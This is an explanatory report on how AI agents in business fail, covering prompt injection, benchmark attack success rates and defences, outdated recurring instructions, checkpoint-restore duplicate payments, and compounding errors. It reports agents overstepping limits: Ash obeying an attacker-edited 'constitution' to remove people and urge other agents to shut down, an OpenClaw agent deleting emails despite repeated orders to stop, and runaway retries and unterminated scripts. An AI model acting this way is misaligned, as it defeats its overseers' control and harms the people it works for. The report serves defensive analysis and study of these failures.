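A researcher who was not Ash's owner succeeded with a slower, friendlier approach. The researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The document was on an outside website where the researcher could keep editing it, and later edits added special days on which the agent was to behave in particular ways. Ash refused about half of the requests to act on the document, but the researcher reworded the entry after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. It removed people from the server, tried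 to persuade other agents to shut down, and shared the link with them without being asked.

Ash had approved a link, and the text behind it could change at any time. The same thing could happen at the distributor if the agent's notes included an instruction to follow "the ordering rules on the supplier's website". The supplier, or anyone who broke into its website, could then rewrite the agent's rules without sending the agent a message.

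### How often injections succeed

The success rate of an injection is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. VentureBeat gives results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the model failed.

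The broadest comparison of current models is a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm that holds public contests in attacking AI models. Gray Swan built it with the model developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. It has 37 scenarios, some involving unintended payments, and 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models. Anthropic reports the results as the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of tries.

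| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attacks succeeded within 15 tries in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and in 24% to 53% of cases against most of the others. The Claude models ran without their special protections against injection. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the contests, because contestants tailor their attacks to their target. Nearly all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it operated a graphical interface (4.1% within 15 tries). No attack succeeded when it used software tools, which is closer to how an agent handles an inbox.

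At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who sent one forged message to each of 1,000 similar agents could expect about one success. A rate low enough to reassure a single firm may therefore do less to discourage attackers.

The figures also depend on the attacks in the test. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 tries for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, the model's rate was 4.8% on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The Decoder also reported that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In September's set of 110 browser scenarios, attacks succeeded in seven with safeguards off and in none with them on.

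Tests with fixed attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. Anthropic therefore also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. The next table gives Fable 5.1's results in these tests and in the browser test, which used a fixed set of attacks. The safeguards are probes that inspect incoming text for signs of an injection. In the browser test, a second filter also checked the agent's actions before they took effect.

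| Test | Tries per scenario | Tries that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, fixed attacks | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Graphical interface, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Coding, older Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

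Anthropic describes the test as deliberately generous to the attacker, so the last row may look more alarming than it is. Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and each failed attempt risks discovery if the firm checks its suspicious mail. If nobody at the distributor does, an attacker could send 200 emails over a few months at little risk.

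The coding results also depend on which model answered. When a filter suspects that a request involves dangerous cybersecurity work, Anthropic's system hands it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests in the stronger test went to the older model. Every successful attack came through that model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests may have been milder, since the filter had let them through. Still, a firm that picks a model for its resistance to injection should find out whether that model will be the one that processes its messages.

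Firms often use cheaper models for routine jobs like sorting an inbox, so those models matter here too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that one of them, Claude Haiku 5.5, has also improved.

Most of these numbers come from one company's reports. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use, and for three of them it gave results for more than one number of attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. Customers can't tell whether a model is resistant if its developer publishes no results.

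### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy for a false sender is to have the harness check identity instead of the model. The harness can keep a table of who may decide what, tied to account numbers or to addresses that have passed DMARC, and refuse any action that the table doesn't allow. With this check, a new display name would not have helped Ash's impostor. Someone has to maintain the table as people change jobs and suppliers change addresses, and an honest supplier writing from a new account has to wait until it is updated. The check also can't detect a hijacked account, because the thief writes from a listed address.

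Confirmation through a second channel helps with hijacked accounts. When an email from the owner's account tells the agent to order fryer baskets from an unknown supplier, the agent sends a question to the owner's phone and waits for the answer. The second channel has to be independent of the first, and its contact details have to come from the firm's own records, not from the message being checked. Doug and Mira broke the first condition when they messaged a supposedly stolen account to ask whether it had been stolen.

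If confirming an order by phone took five minutes and the distributor placed 40 orders a day, someone would spend more than three hours a day on confirmations, and there would be little point in having an agent. It makes more sense to reserve confirmation for rare and risky changes, such as a first order from a new supplier, a new person with authority to approve, or changed bank details. Even then, an owner who gets several such questions a day may start approving them without reading them.

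Developers train models to resist injection by ranking the sources of their instructions. Rules from the firm that set up the agent come first, then requests from the user, then text that arrives through a tool. The training rewards the model for following the user when a web page or document contradicts them. This method needs no change to the harness and probably accounts for much of the recent progress. However, a trained model can still follow injected text, and one trained too strongly to resist it will ignore text it should act on.

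Email makes the ranking harder to apply. The owner's instructions may reach the agent through the same mail tool as a stranger's, so an agent that ignored every instruction in an email would ignore the owner too, along with ordinary requests from suppliers, such as to confirm a delivery by Thursday. A firm can have the owner give orders only in a separate, authenticated app, which is safer but less convenient. Or the harness can give verified mail a higher rank, but the ranking is then only as reliable as the verification.

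Filters are another defense. Anthropic uses probes to check incoming text and a filter to check outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past both. Each filter takes computing time and will sometimes stop a legitimate email or order, which a person then has to release.

The strongest remedies prevent untrusted text from determining which actions the agent can take. One such design splits the work between two models. The first receives only the owner's instructions and writes a plan, such as to read the supplier's latest email, find the price of the 12-inch pans, and order ten cases if the price is at most $20. The second model reads the email but has no tools and can only return the price as a number. The harness checks that the answer is a number and carries out the plan. If the email contains an instruction to order from somebody else, no step in the plan can act on it.

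This design protects the agent's choice of actions, but a forged email can still give a false price, which the plan will use. The design also makes the agent less useful. Much of a purchasing manager's mail needs a response that nobody planned, as when a supplier says the pans are discontinued and suggests another model. The plan has no step for that, so the agent has to stop and ask, because letting the email shape a new plan would remove the protection.

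A cruder way to get some of this benefit is to limit what any one agent can do. Under Meta's Rule of Two, which Shapira and colleagues cite, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three abilities: taking in untrusted content, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and making changes or communicating externally. The distributor's agent has all three. The firm could comply by having an agent read the mail and draft orders for a person to release, but it would lose part of the saving that made the agent attractive.

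### Can a better model solve the problem?

The case for solving the problem inside the model rests on how fast attack success rates have fallen. In February, an attacker with 200 tries usually succeeded against Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface. In September, an attacker with as many tries succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 14 scenarios, and in only two of 2,800 attempts overall, although the two tests may not have been identical. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a remark that Willison (2026) reposted, and found this more exciting than any of the model's other scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed later in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Few office workers would obey a command printed in a catalogue,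 even though people have no formal rule for separating instructions from information either.

Shapira and colleagues, however, argue that the weakness comes from mixing instructions and data in one context, and that better engineering around the model won't remove it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Gray Swan's tests lend this some support, since attack success rates that had looked close to zero have risen again each time it strengthened its attacks. An attacker needs only one success and can practice privately on any commercially available model.

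The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they apply different standards. A model that obeys a forged message once in a thousand tries is good enough for sorting mail, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but not as the only barrier between a public inbox and a bank account. If failure rates keep falling, models will become good enough for more tasks, but a firm would still be unwise to rely on the model alone for payments.

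A better model can do less about forged senders than about injection. If a thief is using the owner's real mailbox, the model's context may contain no sign that the owner didn't write the email about the fryer baskets. A careful model can still notice that the request is unusual and ask about it, but a model that resists injection better isn't necessarily more careful in this way. In Anthropic's behavioural tests, the model behind Fable 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, although it was harder to inject on Gray Swan's benchmark.

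## Recurring outdated instructions

A clear instruction from the right person can still do harm after the facts behind it have changed. Suppose the distributor's purchasing manager told the agent last year to order a $400 box of 50 kitchen thermometers whenever a shared stock spreadsheet shows fewer than 100 thermometers. The agent checks the spreadsheet every 30 minutes. The spreadsheet counts thermometers on order as well as those on the shelf, so each order pushes the number back above 100, and the agent buys no more until sales bring it down again.

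Then the firm moves its stock records to a new inventory system. Nobody deletes the old sheet, which stays at 80. The agent still checks that sheet, so it orders a box. The order appears only in the new system, so half an hour later the agent orders another. Each order is for the right product at the right price, and each invoice is far below the $10,000 limit.

The manager never told the agent when to stop, because the rising number made it stop. After the move, orders no longer raised the number, and the instruction included no other condition for stopping.

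The thermometer order is a scheduled task with no end date. An old instruction can also take effect again through a stored note that nobody revises, unlimited retries, or a restored session in which the agent repeats completed actions.

### Scheduled tasks with no end

In the two-week test of OpenClaw agents by Shapira and colleagues, one agent fell into a mild case of endless repetition before anyone had tried to attack the agents. The researchers had told it to check its email and respond when appropriate. It repeatedly replied to emails it had already answered, because the instruction did not specify when it was finished with a message. The researchers first told it to devise its own way of tracking replies, and after several days of revisions they restricted it to unread emails.

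The unread mark is a better record than the agent's memory because the mail system keeps it, so it survives when the agent starts a new conversation. But it shows whether someone has opened a message, not whether anyone has answered it. If a warehouse worker at the distributor opened a supplier's email first, an agent that replies only to unread messages would never answer it.

Shapira and colleagues also tried to create endless tasks on purpose. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to watch its files until they stopped changing. Ash checked for about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped. The researcher then asked it to write the time of each check into a file and to monitor that same file. Ash started two background scripts with no condition for ending, one to update the file and one to watch it, and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked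 what would happen with ten files, Ash listed wasted resources and the difficulty of stopping the scripts later, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

In another attempt, the researcher, who had no authority over either agent, casually asked Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages. They did so for about an hour, then ended the scheduled jobs that relayed the messages. Flux had also created a scheduled job on the owner's server to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

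The agents in this test rarely scheduled anything unless told to, and before a software update on 10 February, many of their scheduled jobs failed to run. The test therefore gives little reason to fear that agents will start recurring work on their own, but it does suggest that an agent asked for recurring work may set it up without an end point.

### Notes that nobody revises

A note in an agent's memory can make it keep following an outdated instruction, even without a timer. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that reimburses a friend for dinner on Venmo. The agent looks up the friend's phone number, finds the matching account, pays, and saves the account in its notes. Later the number passes to somebody else. When the agent is asked to pay the same number again, it uses the saved account without repeating the lookup and sends the money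 to the wrong person.

To measure how agents handle such changes, Ren and Zhang built 787 tasks in simulated apps for payments, messages, email, music and files. The agent attempted each task six times. After the third attempt, the researchers changed the app's database, without telling the agent, so that the correct answer or recipient was different. In a control version, the database stayed the same. The main tests used Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model. The success rates and costs below come from the last three attempts at 700 of the tasks. The last column shows the number of payments, messages and other actions aimed at the wrong target, out of 849 attempts at tasks that required an action.

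| Agent's memory | Success, no change | Success after the change | Cost per success after the change (index) | Wrong-target actions after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes used without checking | 83.4% | 18.4% | 379 | 143 |
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% | 219 | 1 |
| Notes checked before use | 80.7% | 70.6% | 163 | 1 |

Using notes without checking them was the best choice while nothing changed, but by far the worst after something did. In all 1,260 cases where a saved answer had gone out of date, the agent repeated it.

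After the change, the agent with unchecked notes completed 43.3% of the tasks that required an action, compared with 40.6% for the agent that checked, because the unchecked notes still helped with the parts that had stayed the same. A firm that counted only completed tasks would therefore have preferred the agent with unchecked notes, even though it paid strangers.

Every task in the experiment changed, whereas most notes in an office stay true for months. The 18.4% figure therefore applies only once a note is out of date, and doesn't measure how often that happens. The agent in the experiment also had no hint that anything had changed. The distributor's agent would be in much the same position if the email about the new inventory system went only to the warehouse staff.

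Agents have trouble even when they do receive new information. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. For example, a user says he cycles to work every day, mentions months later that he has broken his leg, and then asks for help planning his commute. The researchers buried the two remarks in long conversation histories and tested each model in three ways. They asked whether the old fact still held, asked a question that assumed it did, and made an ordinary request that depended on the new fact.

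The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as the user's home city, Gemini recognised the change in 92% of cases if asked directly, but objected in only 30% if the question assumed the old fact. For indirect changes like the broken leg, the figures were 69% and 14%. These models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

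A standing instruction, like a question, can presuppose an outdated fact. For example, "Order a box if the sheet shows fewer than 100" presupposes that the firm still keeps its stock figures in the sheet. An agent that had read about the new inventory system might correctly tell a manager who asked where the stock records are, but still open the old sheet the next time it checks stock.

Adding a memory system helped less than one might expect. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing systems they tested. When new information undermined an old entry, LightMem found that entry in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Both the old and new facts then stayed in memory, and the old one usually ranked first when a question mentioned it.

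The researchers' prototype, CUPMem, compares each new piece of information with existing notes as it comes in and marks the notes that no longer hold. It also searches related topics, so news of an injury can lead it to a note about cycling. CUPMem raised the score of the small model GPT-4o-mini from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from questions about the old fact. On ordinary requests that depended on the new fact, the model still succeeded only 32% of the time when the change was direct and 43% when it was indirect.

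*PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which of an agent's notes depend on others, so that when one note becomes invalid, the notes based on it do too. The system keeps the old notes as history, since a firm may need to know what information its agent was relying on at an earlier date. The paper's benchmark of 100 cases supplied the links between notes. A working agent would have to identify those links itself, and a missed link would leave an outdated note in use.

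### Retries with no limit

A retry repeats an instruction because the last attempt failed. Retrying is sensible when the cause is temporary, such as a brief overload on a supplier's server, but useless when the cause is permanent, because every attempt will fail for the same reason.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report by Google's security consultancy, describes the most expensive documented example, which Churchill (2026) also recounts in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. An unnamed global financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted null value, meaning a damaged entry in a field that should have been marked as empty. When a tool it called to format the record failed, the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction, making more than 15,000 requests to paid software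 services in under an hour. The failure, which involved no attacker, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

That is more than four requests a second, averaging about $3.30 each. Ordinary software usually limits its retries by waiting longer after each failure. A program that waits one second before its first retry and doubles the wait each time can make only 11 retries in an hour.

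Retries are harder to count when a language model makes them. A conventional program sends the same request each time, so a counter can recognise the repetition. A model may change the wording, choose another tool or split the task differently, so a harness that limits only identical requests would miss these retries. The harness has to count every attempt at the same task, such as repairing a particular ledger entry.

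The agent could also write directly to the billing databases, and Churchill argues that this access is why it disrupted real transactions as well as wasting money. If the agent had only been allowed to propose corrections, the same loop would still have cost money but could not have changed the live records. Churchill's company sells AI services and advertises its own controls in the article. However, the main facts come from Mandiant, and Pogorelec (2026) also reported the case for the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

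### Restored sessions and idempotency keys

Some retries are dangerous because the first attempt succeeded. Suppose the distributor's agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through. If it does nothing, the supplier may go unpaid, and if it tries again, it may pay twice.

Programmers avoid this dilemma by making actions idempotent, so that requesting an action several times has the same effect as requesting it once. Setting a reorder level to 100 is already idempotent. To make a $500 payment idempotent, a payment service can use an idempotency key, a unique reference that the sender attaches to the request. The service stores each key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result and moves no money.

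This works if the sender creates the key once, saves it, and reuses it for every retry. A conventional program does so, but an agent may not, as *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains.

Many harnesses save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's state from which it can resume after a crash. In a hypothetical example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The harness saves a checkpoint, the model makes up a unique reference for the payment, and the bank makes the transfer. The agent then contacts a service that confirms receipts, gets a garbled reply and crashes. The harness restores the checkpoint, which has no record of the payment, so the model writes the request again with a new reference. The bank finds no match for that reference and sends Bob another $500. Both payments look legitimate in the bank's records because each has its own reference.

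The key failed because the model created it after the checkpoint, so restoring the checkpoint erased it. Setting the model to always choose its most likely output would not reliably help because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change what a model writes from one run to the next.

The researchers tested this with Claude Code, a coding agent, running on the open model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten trials without one. The researchers placed the checkpoint just before the payment, where a restore does the most damage, so the trials show how the duplication happens but don't measure how often it would happen in a firm.

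Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated or misdirected actions in 12 widely used agent systems, including emails sent twice and customers charged repeatedly. Most are bug reports from users, and the causes of the errors vary. Wang and colleagues summarise a security analysis of five systems that demonstrated double payments and unauthorised forwarding of mail after agents resumed from a checkpoint.

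Restoring a session can also bring back permissions that the agent has already used. Suppose the distributor's owner approves the purchase of a $12,000 oven with a single-use code. The agent buys the oven, the harness restores an earlier checkpoint, and the agent again holds the code, with no record of having used it. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated approval service. Both attempts to reuse a code succeeded when the service checked only that the code was authentic, but the service rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used codes.

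*Safe to Resume?* (2026) adds that an agent may make a different decision after a restore, even from the same checkpoint. If its saved plan refers to "the current time" without recording the actual time, the phrase refers to a different time when the agent resumes. Saving more often doesn't remove the risk of repeated actions. If the harness saves its progress after each payment, a crash between the payment and the save leads to a second payment. If it saves first, a crash before the payment leaves a record of a payment that never happened.

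Researchers have paid little attention to recurring outdated instructions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any way to return an agent to an earlier state. It warns that recovery can itself resend a payment or restore a revoked permission.

### A restriction lost in compaction

An agent can also lose an instruction that should still apply. If the summary made during compaction keeps a task but omits a restriction on it, the agent continues the task with more freedom than it was given.

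Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported such a case in February 2026. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, she said she had asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the restriction and began deleting old emails.

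Yue sent the agent four messages, one a minute, from 6:00 to 6:03 pm. She asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, and then twice told it to stop. Her screenshots show that the agent kept going and that its commands included a comment to keep looping until everything old was gone. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she stopped it by ending the programs on the computer that hosted it.

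Public records differ on the damage. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. Yue's own explanation fits the sequence of events, but it accounts only for the start of the deletions, because the orders to stop came later and a summary written before them could not have left them out.

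Before the incident, Yue had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, though she thought she might have missed one. *AI agents behaving badly*, published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, quotes her calling the incident a "rookie mistake". If it was, it was an easy one to make, because a small test inbox fits in the context and so could not expose a problem that begins when the context is full.

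OpenClaw partly guards against this by prompting the agent to save important information to memory before compaction, as Shapira and colleagues describe. This works only if the model recognises that a short remark about waiting for approval is important. Putting the restriction in the standing instruction files is more dependable because OpenClaw loads them into the context on every turn, although its agents can edit those files too. Withholding permission to delete is safest because that restriction doesn't depend on any text.

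Compaction can also revive an outdated instruction. Suppose the distributor's manager notices the thermometers piling up and tells the agent in conversation to stop ordering them. The agent stops, but a week later the harness summarises the conversation and omits the manager's remark. The scheduled task is still in place, so at the next round the agent reads 80 and resumes ordering.

### Knight Capital's old code

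Automated systems repeated outdated instructions long before language models existed. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because a computer ran trading code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes the events. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

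The code, called Power Peg, split a customer's order into many smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter added up the shares bought or sold and stopped the code once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. After that, the code could not detect when an order was complete, but this did no harm while nobody used it.

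In July 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers that routed its orders. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The software was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the new type of order correctly, but on the eighth the setting started Power Peg.

The eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were filled but did not pass this on. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders resulted in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

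From about 8:01 am, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. When the trouble started, the technology team tried to fix it while the system was still trading by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

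The distributor's stock sheet and Knight's counter both signaled to a machine when it had bought enough. Each stopped doing so after someone moved something for an unrelated reason, while the part that placed the orders kept working as written.

Knight's code was predictable. The SEC observed that a test in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter, and a second technician could have spotted the missed server. Testing an agent is less conclusive, because the model may act differently next time. But unlike Power Peg, an agent reading the distributor's inbox might notice a supplier's puzzled email about the twentieth box of thermometers.

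Knight had a smaller accident of the same kind in October 2011. After a weekend test with artificial data, one of its trading desks kept using that data to quote prices on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to a checklist and limited the hours of the system involved, but it didn't ask whether its other systems might rely on outdated data. The SEC (2013) later fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

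### Expiry dates and stop conditions

The simplest remedy for a forgotten task is an expiry date, after which the harness refuses to run it unless someone renews it. This works even if the model doesn't detect that the task is outdated. But an expiry date that suits a monthly report would be far too late for a task that runs every half hour, so the thermometer order also needs a limit on the number of boxes. The harness should send a reminder before a task expires, because the distributor may run out of thermometers if the order lapses while the manager is on holiday.

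A stop condition ends or pauses a task when something specific happens. For the thermometers, it could be "After ordering a box, don't order another until the number in the sheet has risen." The manager had assumed this without writing it down. In the stock-sheet case, the agent would buy one unnecessary box and then wait. A retry needs a similar condition, such as handing a ledger entry to a person after three failed repairs. A spending cap can stop loops that nobody foresaw.

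The condition also has to be possible to meet. Ash finished its first file-watching task because the files eventually stopped changing. In the second task, every check changed the file Ash was watching, so the file would never have stopped changing.

### Checking the premise before each run

An expiry date is a guess about when the facts will change. The alternative is to check whether they have changed. In the method that Ren and Zhang tested, the agent saves each note with the facts it rests on and a small program that can look them up. The harness runs the program before the agent uses the note. If the facts are the same, the agent uses the note. Otherwise, it works out the answer again. In the Venmo example, the program would check which contact now has the phone number.

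Ren and Zhang compared this approach with others in 5,000 artificial settings that varied how fast facts changed and how many facts each answer depended on.

| Policy | Correct answers | Average cost (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the note | 87.2% | 4.9 |
| Discard the note after a fixed time | 94.7% | 5.7 |
| Check the facts behind the note | 99.97% | 8.0 |
| Check everything nearby | 100% | 9.6 |
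| Work out the answer again every time | 100% | 11.6 |

Expiry times took little work and caught more than half of the errors. That may be enough for a note about which pan sizes sell best, but a payment easily justifies the extra work of checking. Checks save nothing when an answer depends on so many facts that looking them all up takes as much work as starting again. In a separate test with a real model and repeated changes, a more elaborate version of the method that also told the model what had changed beat expiry times by 19 percentage points and cost 40% to 48% less.

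Checking too much can also cause errors. For one type of question, the policy of checking everything nearby rejected 41.3% of still-valid notes because something irrelevant had changed.

The stock sheet exposes a weakness in this remedy. Suppose the saved fact is "the sheet shows 80 thermometers". The harness checks the sheet before each order, finds 80, and approves the order every time. The check has to cover the assumption that failed, which is that somebody still updates the sheet. The harness could check the date of the last edit, or compare the sheet with the number of boxes the warehouse has received. But someone has to think of this assumption in advance, and people seldom write down assumptions that seem obvious.

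### A record of finished actions

For restored sessions, the harness needs a record of what the agent has already done, kept outside the checkpoint so that a restore can't erase it. ACRFence, which Zheng and colleagues propose, logs every irreversible action. When a restored agent makes a request, a second model compares it with the log. If the request repeats a logged payment with a new reference, the system returns the earlier result without paying again. If the recipient or another important detail differs, the system blocks the request until someone confirms that the new action is intended. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested the system, and they acknowledge that the second model could misclassify a request or be manipulated by an attacker's wording.

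A firm can handle many payments without a second model if the harness creates the idempotency key from facts that don't change, such as the supplier's name and the invoice number. The same invoice then produces the same key no matter how the model phrases its request. This works less well for orders, which often have no number until the agent places them. A key made from the product and the date would block an accidental second order, but it would also block an intentional one on a day when thermometers sell unusually fast.

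An idempotency key would not have prevented the thermometer orders, because each round is a new task and its order correctly gets a new key. The supplier has no reason to treat it as a duplicate. The record of finished actions could still help if the harness put it in the agent's context before each round. The agent would then see that it had ordered a box half an hour earlier and that the sheet still showed 80, which is a good reason to ask the manager before buying another.

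## How one error grows through steps, repetitions and other agents

A misread email, a forged message or an outdated instruction often produces only one wrong note or order at first. The eventual damage depends on how many more steps the agent takes, how often it repeats a harmful action before somebody notices, and how many other agents rely on what it wrote. A short formula describes each kind of growth, but real agents depart from all three formulas in important ways.

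### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making an error at every step. Call that chance p, and let n be the number of steps in the task. The agent gets one step right with probability 1 − p and all n steps right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of an error at each step is 1%, the chance of at least one error in a 100-step task is 63%. Reducing the chance per step to 0.1% lowers the total to 10%.

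A step might be reading an email, looking up a stock level or writing an order. If the distributor's agent takes five steps at each of its 48 daily checks, it takes 240 steps a day. It would make at least one error on 91% of days if p is 1%, and on 21% of days if p is 0.1%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps an agent can complete without an error. For a desired success rate s, the number is ln(s) / ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. An agent with an even chance of success can complete 69 steps when p is 1% and 693 when p is 0.1%. Improving a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step hardly changes its results on a short test, but lets it handle tasks ten times as long.

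The formula holds only if the chance of error stays the same throughout the task, whatever has happened before, and if the agent never corrects itself. It also doesn't measure how much harm the errors cause.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the chance of error stays constant, using a task that needs no planning. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which doesn't fit with a nearly perfect first turn.

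To test whether the models were struggling with the growing length of the conversation or with their own earlier mistakes in it, the researchers replaced the models' past answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. Even when all the past answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased. The researchers explain this by arguing that a model trained to predict how a text continues tends to continue an error-filled text with more errors. Larger models were no less prone to this.

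This effect makes a second and third error more likely but can't change the chance of the first, because until then the context contains no mistake to imitate. Errors would therefore come in clusters. A firm that found one wrong price in its agent's notes would have reason to check the other entries from the same conversation.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer largely avoided the effect, and they could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. Among the 2025 models tested, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, whereas DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, failed at four. Imitation of past errors is therefore probably a smaller problem for agents that reason before each action, but reasoning offers less protection against a false premise. If an agent's notes wrongly list 500 skillets as confirmed by the distributor, the agent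 can reason correctly from that entry and still place a wrong order.

### Time horizons and the half-life of an agent

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures agents by their time horizon, which is the time a person needs for tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

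In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's pattern of successes and failures could be explained by a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The agent's success rate would then halve each time the task grew by the length of the agent's horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would reach an 80% success rate on tasks of about 19 minutes, roughly a third of its horizon.

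METR's own measurements fit this only loosely. The 80% horizon, the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time, was one-sixth to one-quarter of the 50% horizon, or 10 to 15 minutes for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. METR also found that the 80% horizon was doubling nearly as fast as the 50% horizon. If that trend continued, agents would need another 14 to 18 months of progress to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length.

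Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that the risk of failure instead declines as a task goes on. If so, an agent that got through the first hour of a long office task would be less likely to fail in the second.

Zhao shows that time-horizon curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. If half of the distributor's jobs are routine, with a 0.1% chance of error at each step, and the other half are messy, with a 5% chance, the average risk at the first step is about 2.6%. By step 50, only 8% of the messy jobs are still free of errors. Nearly all the error-free jobs are then routine, so their average risk at the next step is 0.5%, even though the risk within each job hasn't changed.

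Repeated attempts at the same task help to distinguish these explanations. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, when an AI attempted one of METR's tasks several times, all its attempts ended the same way in 83% of cases. Independent attempts would have done so in about 60% of cases. An agent that fails a task once is therefore likely to fail it again. For the distributor, asking the same model to reread an ambiguous email is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because whatever misled the model the first time is still there.

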